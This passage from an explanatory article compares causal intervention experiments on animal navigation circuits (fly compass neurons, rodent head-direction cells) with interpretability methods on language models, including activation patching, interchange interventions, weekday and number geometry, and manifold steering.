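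The effect spread through a network to slow-dimension neurons that the light had not targeted. These neurons also accumulated activity, even when the researchers excluded every cell within 50 micrometres of a target. The researchers then activated neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded. In about 36% of pairs of slow-dimension neurons, one neuron influenced the other more strongly than in any pair linking a slow-dimension neuron to a fast-dimension one. Activity along the line also decayed more slowly in mice where slow-dimension neurons influenced each other more strongly (r² = 0.87, eight mice).

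The line attractor is leaky, meaning that activity along it decays. To reproduce the decay in simulations, Vinograd and colleagues had to assume chemical signals that last about 20 seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second for ordinary fast transmission. Slow chemical signals may therefore do much of what precisely tuned connections do in the ring model, which is to sustain activity. Some of the influence between neurons could also pass indirectly, through cells that the researchers didn't see.

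Neither kind of stimulation visibly changed the behaviour of the head-fixed mice. As in the fly, the result is evidence that the circuit's dynamics depend on the state, but not that behaviour does.

### The same test in an artificial network

Activation patching is the closest equivalent in a language model, as in the earlier example of putting an activation from an Eiffel Tower prompt into a run about the Colosseum. Its usual measure is the indirect effect, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* as how much the intervention changes a downstream quantity from its value in the normal run. Researchers usually measure it on the model's output. A large effect shows that the patched activation matters, but not which variable it carries.

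Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a stricter version called an interchange intervention. They begin with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm, so that every swap has a predicted result. Their simplest example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first adds x and y and then adds z. The test goes as follows:

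1. Choose the place in the network where the partial sum x + y might be.
2. Run the network on one input, such as (4, 5, 6), and save the activation at that place.
3. Make the same swap in the hypothesis on paper. Put the partial sum from (4, 5, 6), which is 9, into the calculation for (1, 2, 3). The total should be 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), replace the activation with the saved one, and see whether the answer is 12.
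5. Repeat with other pairs of inputs.

The correct answers for the two inputs are 6 and 15, so an answer of 12 would be strong evidence that the saved activation carried the partial sum. If it carried the whole answer, the network would return 15. Single digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers can check every swap in a network this small. In larger networks, they test a sample and report the fraction of correct predictions, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

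Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. One was based on BERT, an early transformer, and got 88% of the test questions right. Its internal structure partly matched the logical algorithm that had generated the questions. A simpler recurrent network got 46% right and showed no such match.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that performs its task with perfect accuracy, but whose answers after a swap do not always match the hypothesis. Such a mismatch is evidence only against the place the researcher chose for the swap, because the network may represent the variable across several neurons. In that case, the swap has to replace a combination of their activations. Choosing where to intervene was easier in the fly's compass, because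 the EPG neurons lie in order around a visible ring.

### What should change after a swap

Suppose the network from the example is a transformer that has to answer whether the total is over 10. According to the hypothesis, an early layer writes the partial sum into the residual stream, a middle layer adds the third number and writes the total, and the last layer compares the total with 10. The table shows what each quantity would be under this hypothesis and two rivals. In one rival, no later layer reads the partial sum. In the other, the last layer estimates the answer from the partial sum without using the total, which a different part of the network computes.

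| Quantity late in the network | Normal run on 1, 2, 3 | Normal run on 4, 5, 6 | After the swap: hypothesis is right | After the swap: nothing reads the partial sum | After the swap: last layer guesses from the partial sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial sum | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Third number | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Over 10? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The swapped partial sum is still 9 late in the network in all three cases, because the residual stream carries it forward by default. Its persistence is therefore not evidence of active maintenance, unlike the persistence of a bump in the ring model.

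In the transformer, the evidence comes from the total, which the experimenter did not set. It should change from 6 to 12 because the partial sum changed, and the third number should stay at 3. The animal experiments also relied on cells that the light had not targeted. The EPG neurons in the old bump fell silent, and untargeted neurons in the mouse hypothalamus accumulated activity. The requirement to check what was not directly changed carries over to language models, even though the persistence requirement does not, because this check depends only on what the hypothesis predicts for later variables.

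The residual stream carries a value forward only at its own position in the text. If an inserted value later appears at another position, an attention block must have read it and passed it on. Finding it there is evidence that the dynamics use it.

The answer alone would not distinguish the hypothesis from the guessing account here, since both predict "yes". More pairs of inputs would help. A partial sum of 8 and a third number of 1 should give "no", but a network that guesses from a large partial sum may output "yes". No pair of inputs will reveal the error if the network computes the total in a different place from the one the hypothesis names, because swapping the partial sum will still give the right answer every time. The researcher then has to examine the place where the total is supposed to be.

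There are two ways to do that. The first is to train a probe on normal runs and use it to decode the total after the swap, which tests whether the total is present but not whether the last layer uses it. The second is to copy the activation that supposedly contains 12 into a third run, on (0, 0, 1). If the activation contains the total and the last layer uses it, the answer should change from "no" to "yes".

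### Checking the steps in between

The theory behind these swaps already covers internal variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, count an algorithm as a full abstraction of a network only if every variable in the algorithm matches its counterpart in the network after every permitted intervention. To illustrate this, they built a small network by hand that computes whether two pairs of shapes are both matched or both mismatched. It passed every swap, including 531,441 that replaced two variables at once. They also define swaps whose replacement values come from an earlier swap, as in the test on (0, 0, 1).

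The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is a weaker test because it compares only the outputs. Geiger and colleagues define it this way in the same work, as do *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). A high score is therefore evidence that the swapped variable affects the answer as predicted, but not that the steps in between match the hypothesis.

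*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out another limit of interchange interventions. They use only values that the network produces on real inputs, so passing these tests is a weaker condition than matching the algorithm on arbitrary values. The restriction also helps, because the experimenter knows what each inserted value should mean. Patching can still mislead, for example when two natural values form an unnatural combination.

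*Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows how much the choice of variable matters. It tests GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In the standard account, some attention heads (separate units within an attention block) detect the repeated name and steer later heads away from it, so the later heads copy the other name to the output.

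Swapping the output of the later heads gave the predicted answer 99.5% of the time, both in the original model and in one retrained to concentrate the task in fewer connections. Swapping the signal from the earlier heads gave the predicted answer 93% of the time in the retrained model, but only 64.5% in the original. With random connections, the rate was 3% or less, so the earlier heads clearly matter in both models. But the standard account describes the original model less completely than the first test suggested. Both tests measure the final answer, but the second intervenes a step further from it, where the hypothesis has more ways to fail.

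Other recent work looks inside the network directly. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, builds a more interpretable replacement for parts of a model and uses it to graph how features influence one another on a given prompt. The researchers then change some of those features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The notation in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) likewise defines the result of an intervention as the value of every hidden activation and the output.

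*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) describes a protocol that guards against overinterpreting a successful swap. The experimenter calculates beforehand what should change and what should stay the same. Control interventions use the same examples, and a separate check detects cases where the model has copied the answer from the other run, such as a network answering 15 instead of 12 in the addition example. The protocol also measures the effect of blocking and then restoring each proposed link between internal variables.

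A hypothesis may also hold for only some inputs. An accuracy of 80% could mean that the hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right for most inputs and the network handles the rest in another way. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) counts two inputs as consistent only if swapping each of the hypothesis's variables between them has the effect the hypothesis predicts, and then looks for groups in which every pair is consistent.

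## Writing a new state and predicting the behaviour

Kim and colleagues' flies turned more than usual when the bump moved, but almost any disturbance to a brain or a language model changes its behaviour somehow. A better test is to use the hypothesis about what the representation stands for to predict the size and direction of the change, and then check whether the behaviour matches the prediction.

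Suppose a fly is walking a straight course and an experimenter rotates its bump by 60°. If the fly steers by its compass, it should turn 60° in the direction that brings the bump back to where it was. A startled fly might also turn, but it would be as likely to go left as right, and a larger shift of the bump wouldn't make it turn further.

### Rotating the fly's compass

This test needs a fly that is trying to hold a course. Flies walking on a ball often keep a landmark at a seemingly arbitrary angle for hundreds of body lengths, a behaviour called menotaxis. In 2019 Jonathan Green, Vikram Vijayan, Peter Mussells Pires and others in Gaby Maimon's laboratory used menotaxis to test the compass. According to Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals*, their flies often kept a bright bar at the same angle for tens of minutes, and sometimes for over an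 hour. When the researchers made the bar jump sideways, the flies slowed and turned until it was back at the preferred angle. They turned harder after larger jumps.

The researchers then stimulated the EPG neurons to rotate the bump. The flies again slowed, and they turned by an angle proportional to the rotation. Moving the bump therefore had the same effects as moving the landmark, which would be unlikely if the stimulation had only disturbed the flies.

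Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, ran a similar test while recording from a neuron in the pathway to the legs. They moved the bump by stimulating PEN1 neurons, a type of P-EN neuron that carries turning speed to the EPG neurons. They gave these cells a receptor for ATP and then puffed ATP onto them, so the compass registered a turn the fly had not made. In control flies without the receptor in these cells, the bump rarely jumped after a puff.

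Seen from behind, the bump moves anticlockwise when the fly turns right. If the fly turns to bring the bump back to its original position, it should turn right after a clockwise jump and left after an anticlockwise jump. After 18 clockwise and 35 anticlockwise jumps in four flies, the average turns differed in the predicted direction (p < 0.05). The turn brought the bump back to its original position in 40% of trials.

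The direction of these turns is less convincing than it seems, because the researchers measured turning while the bump was on its way back. Turning normally moves the bump, so a fly turning at random would sometimes bring it back by chance, and in those trials the fly would have turned the right way. It would help to know how often the bump returns to an arbitrary earlier position when nobody has moved it. The 2019 result is less open to this objection, because chance returns would not explain why the fly's response resembled its response to a moved bar.

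Rayshubskiy and colleagues also followed the signal towards the legs. They recorded from the left copy of DNa02, a descending neuron two synapses downstream of the compass. It often fired a burst just before the fly turned left to correct its course, but its firing did not increase before corrective right turns. In one experiment, its firing rate accounted for about half the variation in turning speed between trials (R² = 0.51). DNa02 also fires before turns towards an attractive smell, so the burst is evidence that compass-guided turns use one of the fly's ordinary steering pathways.

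PFL2 cells show why experiments should measure the direction of the turn. Like PFL3 cells, which Westeinde and colleagues studied alongside them, they connect the compass to the steering system. Rayshubskiy and colleagues note that activating PFL2 cells strengthens steering without setting its direction. An experimenter who checked only whether stimulation changed steering would see an effect from both cell types, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that both determine which way the fly turns.

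### Moving the goal instead

The fly's turn depends on the difference between its heading and its goal, so an experimenter should also be able to steer it by changing the goal without changing the compass. Mussells Pires and colleagues tested this with FC2 neurons, which have their own bump in the fan-shaped body and connect directly to PFL3 cells.

The researchers first had to separate goal from heading, because the two are nearly the same while a fly walks straight. They made the landmark jump by 90°, held it there for two seconds, and analysed trials in which the fly later returned to its old course, since its goal had presumably stayed the same. The EPG bump rotated by about 90° on average, while the FC2 bump did not move. This result led to the prediction that placing the FC2 bump at two positions should make the fly walk in two directions, separated by the same angle.

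The researchers used a laser to activate FC2 neurons alternately at two spots about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. The full width represents 360°, so the flies' two headings should differ by about 180°. The difference predicted from the spots' exact positions was 173.4°, and the average difference across 16 flies was 166°. An angle picked at random would fall that close to the prediction only about 4% of the time.

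Ten control flies lacked the light-sensitive protein CsChrimson. The laser did not measurably change their FC2 activity, and their headings showed no significant tendency to differ by the predicted angle (p = 0.93, compared with p = 0.0015 in the flies with CsChrimson). The controls are important because the flies with CsChrimson might have been reacting to the laser's light or heat rather than to the change in FC2 activity.

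The experimenters could predict the angle between the two headings, but not either heading by itself. Each fly has its own offset, so stimulating the same spot sent different flies in different directions. Subtracting one heading from the other removes the offset. A similar method should work in a neural network, where the orientation of a circle in the activations is also arbitrary.

Because the spots were nearly opposite, the experiment gives strong evidence of the size of the shift but little evidence of its direction. If the researchers had the map backwards, so that moving the bump left shifted the goal clockwise instead of anticlockwise, the predicted difference would have been −173.4°. That is the same as 186.6°, only 13° from the original prediction. Spots a quarter of the width apart would have tested both size and direction, since 90° clockwise and 90° anticlockwise lead to opposite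 headings.

The predicted behaviour also depended on whether the fly was already walking. Flies standing still when the laser came on took longer to reach the predicted heading, or were less likely to reach it. Flies already walking took longer the further they had to turn, and they walked faster once they faced the predicted direction. These results fit a goal signal that acts through the walking system. An experimenter who tested only resting flies could have concluded that FC2 neurons had little influence on steering.

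Recent work suggests that flies use the same cells when they navigate by smell. Neuroscience News' *Fruit Flies Use Memory to Track Smells* reports that when a fly left an odour plume, its FC2 neurons signalled the direction back to the plume's edge, and that flies with silenced FC2 neurons could not return to it. In a similar task, *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* found that the EPG bump stayed aligned with the fly's heading, with the wind as its landmark.

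### Homing errors that match the drift

Researchers cannot easily set a mammal's head-direction signal to a chosen angle, because the cells are scattered. But they can make the signal drift and see whether the animal's mistakes match the drift. A 2017 rat experiment did this by using light to inhibit a pathway from the nucleus prepositus, in the brainstem. In darkness, the rats' head-direction cells became unstable, although the rats moved around normally. The rats also headed in the wrong direction when they tried to return home, and the size and direction of their errors fell in a range that corresponded to the cells' instability.

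Suppose a rat's home lies due north, and its direction signal has drifted so that the activity that used to occur when the rat faced north now occurs when it faces 30° east of north. A rat that steers by this signal should set off 30° too far east. If the signal has drifted 10° west on another trial, the rat should set off 10° too far west.

Errors that match the cells' drift are stronger evidence than a general impairment because they rule out most alternative explanations. If the rats had merely got worse at finding home, the inhibition might have distracted them, impaired their memory of where home was, or disturbed their sense of balance. None of these explanations predicts a particular error. A rat that set off in a random direction would miss by 90° on average, whether its cells had drifted by 10° or by 60°.

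A trial-by-trial match between drift and error is stronger evidence than a similar overall range, which two unrelated sources of error could share. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* reports such a comparison in mice that searched for a lever in the dark and then ran home. Across trials, the drift in their grid cells' firing patterns correlated with the direction in which they ran home. This was true even of drift during the search, which the route home could not have caused because the mouse had not yet started back. But the researchers did not intervene on the cells, so something else might have caused both the drift and the mouse's error.

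The rat experiment intervened on the brainstem nucleus, upstream of the head-direction cells. That nucleus might also feed a second direction signal that drifts by the same amount, and the rat might use that signal to get home. Even a perfect match between the head-direction cells' drift and the rat's homing error would not rule this out. An experimenter would have to shift the head-direction cells themselves, as Green and colleagues did with the compass neurons in flies.

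### Turning Monday into Wednesday

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues made this kind of prediction about Othello-GPT, a small transformer language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They altered the board position represented in its activations and checked whether the moves it then predicted were legal on the altered board.

Weekdays offer a closer parallel to the compass. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within their activations. Seven evenly spaced days are 360/7, or about 51.4°, apart. If Monday is day 0, day *d* sits at

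(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Suppose a model completes "Two days from Monday is" with "Wednesday", and uses the circle to represent the starting day. Rotating the representation of Monday by two days, or about 102.9°, turns it into that of Wednesday, so the answer should change to Friday. If the rotation only damages the model, the answer may be wrong, but there is no reason to expect Friday more than any other wrong day.

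A change to Friday does not by itself show that the circle represents the starting day. The model might already have worked out the answer and stored it on the circle, in which case rotating the answer from Wednesday by two days would also give Friday. Replacing the point on the circle with the usual point for Wednesday distinguishes between these two explanations.

| What is true of the circle | Answer after rotating it by two days | Answer after inserting the point for Wednesday |
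|---|---|---|
| It holds the starting day, and later layers use it | Friday | Friday |
| It holds the answer, and later layers use it | Friday | Wednesday |
| Nothing reads it | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| The intervention damages the model | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

On a circle of months, a six-month rotation has the same drawback as moving the fly's goal by 180°, because six months forward and six months back end at the same month.

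Engels and colleagues used the replacement method on all 49 combinations of a starting day and a duration from one to seven days. They first reduced the activations to their five directions of greatest variation and fitted a probe that mapped these onto a circle. They then replaced the starting day's point on the circle with another day's and set everything else in the activation to its average, in case the day was also represented there. Each prompt had six possible replacements, for a total of 294 tests per model.

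They measured the model's logit for the original answer minus its logit for the answer expected after the swap. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them to probabilities. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, this difference averaged −2.58, in favour of the expected answer. In a single prompt, a gap that large would make the expected answer about 13 times as likely as the original. In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing just the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation.

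This is good evidence that the models use the circle to work out the answer. A count of changed answers would be more complete, because an average gap between two scores doesn't show how often the expected day beat all six others. Even before any intervention, Mistral answered only 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama only 29, although they got 125 and 143 of the 144 month questions right.

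Engels and colleagues also moved the point to many positions in and around the circle, at 100 angles and at distances from the centre of up to twice the normal radius. The day that Mistral ranked highest depended mainly on the angle. This experiment comes closest to rotating a fly's bump in small steps, and the result suggests that the model reads the day from the angle, as the hypothesis requires.

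GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, close to what guessing would give. A clear circle in a model's activations therefore doesn't mean the model can use it to calculate dates. GPT-2 might still use the circle for something else, such as predicting which day a text will mention next.

### Adding numbers on a helix

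Weekday arithmetic has only seven possible answers, whereas adding two numbers below 100 has 199, so a correct prediction is much less likely to come about by chance. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized models do this. They propose that the models represent a number *a* by a straight-line component and four circles, on which the number goes once round every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. Together these make a kind of helix with nine coordinates:

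a, and then cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A model can add two numbers on such circles by adding their angles. To add 27 and 15 on the circle of ten, where each step is 36°, it adds 252° and 180°. The sum is 432°, which is the same angle as 72°, or a last digit of 2. On the circle of a hundred, each step is 3.6°, and the angles add up to 151.2°, or 42. This circle distinguishes 42 from 52, which have the same angle on the circle of ten. But 42 and 43 are easier to distinguish on the circle of ten, where they are 36° apart.

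To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum such as 61 + 15 and replaced the activation for 61 with one calculated for 27 from the helix. If the model uses the helix, the score for 42 (27 + 15) should rise. They compared this rise with the rises from four other replacements: the real activation for 27, a version of that activation keeping only its main directions of variation, the helix's circles without its straight-line component, and a curve built from powers of *a* instead of circles. They also tried five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, averaged over pairs of prompts.

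| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Main directions of variation | Powers of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

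For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation, and more than twice the effect of the curve built from powers, which had the same number of terms. A helix fitted to numbers in a scrambled order had no effect, so nine adjustable coordinates alone don't explain the result.

The helix did worse than the main directions of variation on three tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, it had only 66% of the effect of the real activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the helix for addition and may use additional structure for other tasks. The evidence for use applies to particular tasks, as it does for head-direction cells, since rodents can do some directional tasks without them.

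The replacement tests whether the model uses the helix for *a*, but not whether it adds by rotating angles. The evidence for rotation comes from the last token, where the model has to produce its answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that activations fitted to a helix for the sum could stand in for the real ones there. At some layers, this nine-coordinate fit worked better than the 27 main directions of variation. The clock account predicts this, although a model could also arrive at a helix for the sum by some other calculation.

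### Changing how long a line seems

Line breaking lets researchers predict a behaviour that changes at a threshold. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, but it receives only tokens, with nothing to mark their length. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve in about six dimensions, even though a linear probe could read the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985).

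One of their prompts ends 42 characters into a line, where the limit is 50 and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters and only eight remain, so the model predicts a line break. If the model uses the curve to count, moving its state to a count of 40 or less should make it predict "aluminum" instead. The prediction should shift gradually as the count is lowered, because the model's count is imprecise. Probes after the second layer had a typical error of about five characters.

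Gurnee and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average activation for the original count and adding the average for another. Making this swap within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. When they deleted the six dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. A general disturbance would have worsened predictions of ordinary words too, so the effect was specific to this task.

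They then used their account of the mechanism to design an input that would mislead the model. Some of the attention heads that count characters attend to the last line break. In code diffs, these heads attend instead to "@@", which can mark a new starting point for the count. If they do the same in ordinary prose, inserting "@@" should make the model underestimate the line's length and make a line break less likely. It did, even though the researchers kept the line's length the same.

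As a control, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few disrupted it substantially, and many of those were pairs from code that the counting heads also attended to. The experiment resembles the one on homing rats because the researchers predicted the direction of an error from a fault in the count. The match would be closer if they had also predicted the size of the error, by placing the symbols at different points on the line and checking whether the model always counted from there.

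### Following the curve

A standard way to steer a language model is to add a fixed vector to its activations, which moves its state in a straight line. If the model's states lie on a curve, that line leaves the curve. For example, Monday and Thursday are about 154° apart on the weekday circle, and halfway along the straight line between them, the state is only 22% of its normal distance from the centre.

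In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each answer. They then moved the model's state from one answer to another in 50 steps, and compared straight paths with paths along the curve. If the model uses the curve to produce its answers, following it from Monday to Thursday should make the model answer Tuesday and then Wednesday on the way.

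On the straight path, the probability jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and sometimes words that weren't days became more likely than any single day. To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve to the model's normal answer probabilities and added up how far the outputs strayed from it along each path. They also worked backwards from a natural sequence of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. They then measured how closely those activations followed the original curve, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

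| Task | Distance from natural outputs, curved path | Distance, straight path | Match to the curve when working backwards | Match of a straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Outputs on the straight paths strayed nearly three times as far on average. The backward search is useful because it found paths close to the curve without requiring the activations to stay on it. The match was weakest for ages, where much of the path the search found lay away from the curve.

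The jumps on the straight path seem to conflict with the results of Engels and colleagues. On a flat circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday still passes through the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a model that used only the angle should give those answers in order. The model probably jumps instead because the curve isn't a flat circle. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve in 64 dimensions, where it can bend in many directions, as the character count curve does. Engels and colleagues changed the state only within a plane and set the rest of it to its average.

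The two experiments also tested different things. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of a 32-layer model and grouped the activations by the correct answer, not by the starting day. Their result is evidence that the output depends on the curved representation of the answer, but it is little evidence about whether the model used a curve to calculate that answer. This is the account in the second row of the weekday table. Swapping the starting day in an early layer is a better test of the calculation.

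A further prediction is that steering one variable should leave others unchanged. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this by assigning arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and prompting the model with long random walks across it, from which it learned the layout. Moving the model's state along one axis of the fitted surface changed the horizontal position with little effect on the vertical one, and moving it along the other axis did the reverse. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar case with a model's representation of a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. Steering in a straight line moved the centre from 300 to 500 but also made the distribution much wider, whereas following the curve moved the centre and kept the width about the same.

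The improvement probably depends on how curved the states are. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that steering along curved paths worked better than straight steering on datasets whose activations were more curved. Success also doesn't prove that the model contains a smooth curve, because a path through closely spaced clusters might steer the model just as well. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) introduces a way to follow the activations without labelling them first, but its data consist of a few hundred facts in about 21 wordings each, and it does not claim that a true smooth manifold exists.

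For ordinary steering vectors, even the direction of the change in behaviour is often hard to predict. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) attributes this to geometry that differs between inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the usual method shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs, which an average over all inputs can hide. It also identifies "sharp" directions, along which a tiny change to the steering vector changes behaviour greatly. In tests on three model families, steering along these directions reversed the intended effect on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. Searching only for the largest change in output would pick out these directions first, although they gave the least control over the model's behaviour.

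## Lesions, silencing and ablation: is the representation necessary?

Stimulating neurons can show that they are able to change behaviour, but the animal might normally manage without them. To find out, researchers destroy the neurons, or stop them from sending signals, and see what the animal can no longer do. The results fit the theory of the compass well in flies, but often don't in rats.

### Flies without a working compass

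If a fly uses its compass to hold a course, it should need EPG neurons to fly at, say, 100° to the sun, but not to fly straight towards it, because then it only has to turn towards whichever side the sun is on.

Giraldo and colleagues (2018) silenced EPG neurons in tethered flying flies, and Green and colleagues (2019) silenced them in walking flies. Sullivan, Warren and Doe (2019) confirmed the result in flight in *Temporal identity establishes columnar neuron morphology, connectivity, and function*. They gave the neurons an extra potassium channel, which keeps a cell from firing, and let each fly steer relative to a small bright spot that stood in for the sun. Normal flies choose many different headings, and each fly tends to hold its own. Flies with silenced EPG neurons mostly kept the spot in front of them and held their headings less steadily, but they oriented to a dark vertical stripe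 as well as normal flies did.

The spared abilities make this result informative, because flies that could barely see or steer would have done badly with the stripe too. These flies also tended to head for the spot, which a fly can do without a compass. A generally impaired fly should instead wander in all directions, so this tendency is evidence against the possibility that any damage would disrupt arbitrary headings first because they are harder to hold.

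Mussells Pires and colleagues compared flies' ability to face the wind with their ability to return to a remembered direction, testing both in the same flies less than a minute apart. A ring of 36 tubes blew air at each fly from a fixed direction in its virtual world, and a bright bar served as a landmark. The flies turned to face the wind. After 30 seconds the researchers stopped the wind and made the bar jump by 180°. Normal flies usually turned until the bar was back where it had been, so they were following a remembered direction. Flies with silenced EPG neurons faced upwind while the wind blew but did not return to that direction afterwards. The silencing lasted throughout the task, so the flies may have failed either to form the memory or to use it.

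A change in which heading flies choose is weaker evidence that the representation is necessary than a failure to hold a heading. Sullivan and colleagues also reduced the activity of a developmental gene, *eyeless*, for one day in larvae, around the time that EPG neurons form. As adults, these flies kept the spot 64° from straight ahead on average, compared with about 107° in control flies, but they held their headings just as steadily. Their EPG neurons may have developed abnormally, although the researchers could not rule out an effect on other neurons.

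The silencing results also apply only to the behaviours that researchers have tested. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (Weisman, Mohren and colleagues, 2025) reports that many flies keep roughly the same walking direction for a week or more, and return to it after a night in darkness. These flies meander more than flies in ordinary menotaxis, and Weisman and colleagues treat the two as different behaviours for now. The longer-lasting behaviour may or may not need the same neurons.

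### A loss of the predicted size

A model of the circuit can predict how severe a deficit should be, as well as which ability should be impaired. Mussells Pires and colleagues tested such a prediction with PFL3 neurons, which compare the fly's heading with its goal. Their genetic tools reached only about 10 of the 24 cells in each brain. Menotaxis might not have revealed the damage, because flies choose their own direction in that task and could have chosen one that the remaining cells still supported. Partly for this reason, the researchers developed the wind task, in which each fly had to remember six directions that the experimenters had chosen.

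Researchers blocked the output of PFL3 cells in flies with tetanus toxin and gave control flies an inactive form of the toxin. Depending on the experiment, flies with blocked cells oriented correctly along 0.55 to 1.33 fewer directions than controls. Simulations of the circuit with 7 to 17 cells silenced predicted a loss of about this size.

An unwell fly would also have done worse, but we would not expect its decline to match the simulation. The match is loose, though, because the simulations covered a wide range of cell numbers. The evidence was also much weaker in the first run of the experiment (p = 0.04) than in the second (p = 0.0000005). The genetic line also affected some other cell types. A second line gave a similar but weaker result, which helps only a little because the two lines share one of their two genetic switches and may affect some of the same unintended cells. The case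 that PFL3 neurons steer the fly is strong mainly because stimulating them on one side also makes the fly turn.

### Rats that lose the signal and still find their way

Destroying the lateral mammillary nuclei on both sides of a rat's brain permanently abolishes the heading signal in the anterodorsal thalamus. Dillingham and Vann review a series of experiments in which rats with this damage often did as well as healthy rats on tasks that depend on direction, even though losing the signal should impair performance.

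In the T-maze, the experimenter first makes the rat enter one arm and then lets it choose, with food in the arm it has not just visited. Rats with lesions performed normally. But a rat can solve this task by smell, or by remembering which end of the room it has just been to. Vann therefore ran the two halves of each trial in two mazes side by side, so smells and marks in the first maze couldn't help. On some trials, this also made direction and place conflict, because going in the opposite direction took the rat back to the same part of the room. The rats with lesions were now mildly impaired. Vann then turned off the lights, which made direction the most useful cue because the rats could no longer see the room. The rats with lesions did as well as the others, even though a missing compass should have impaired them most in this condition.

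The radial maze has eight arms, 45° apart, and seems to need a finer sense of direction. Rats with lesions were unimpaired here too, even when the experimenters stopped them from seeing the room or made cues inside the maze less useful. The lesions did have effects, because the same rats did worse on other spatial tasks, and a marker of neural activity was lower than normal in their retrosplenial cortex, an area that also contains head-direction cells.

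Lesions did cause deficits in water mazes, but most faded. In these mazes, a rat swims through cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden under the surface. When the platform was in a new place each session, rats with lesions were worse at first but caught up with practice. When it stayed in one place, they learned as well as the controls and had trouble only after the experimenters moved it to the opposite side. In a rectangular pool, where the rats had to use the lengths of the walls to find the right corners, they did very badly early in training but were normal by the end.

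Dillingham and Vann's first explanation is that rats without the head-direction signal switch to another strategy. Rats navigating upside down provide some evidence for this, because their brains are intact but their head-direction signal is severely degraded. They could reliably find an escape hole from two starting places if there were clear landmarks, but not from four. Two routes are few enough to learn as habits. A switch to habits would also explain why the lesions mainly affect fast, flexible learning. It explains performance on the radial maze less well, since Dillingham and Vann doubt that rats could rely on habits there from the start.

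Another possibility is that a second pathway supplies direction. Researchers do not know how every region with head-direction cells relates to the lateral mammillary nuclei. One candidate route carries signals from the balance organs through a different part of the thalamus to the parietal cortex. If this route provides an independent heading, parietal cells should keep their tuning after mammillary lesions. As of 2019, Dillingham and Vann knew of no one who had tested this.

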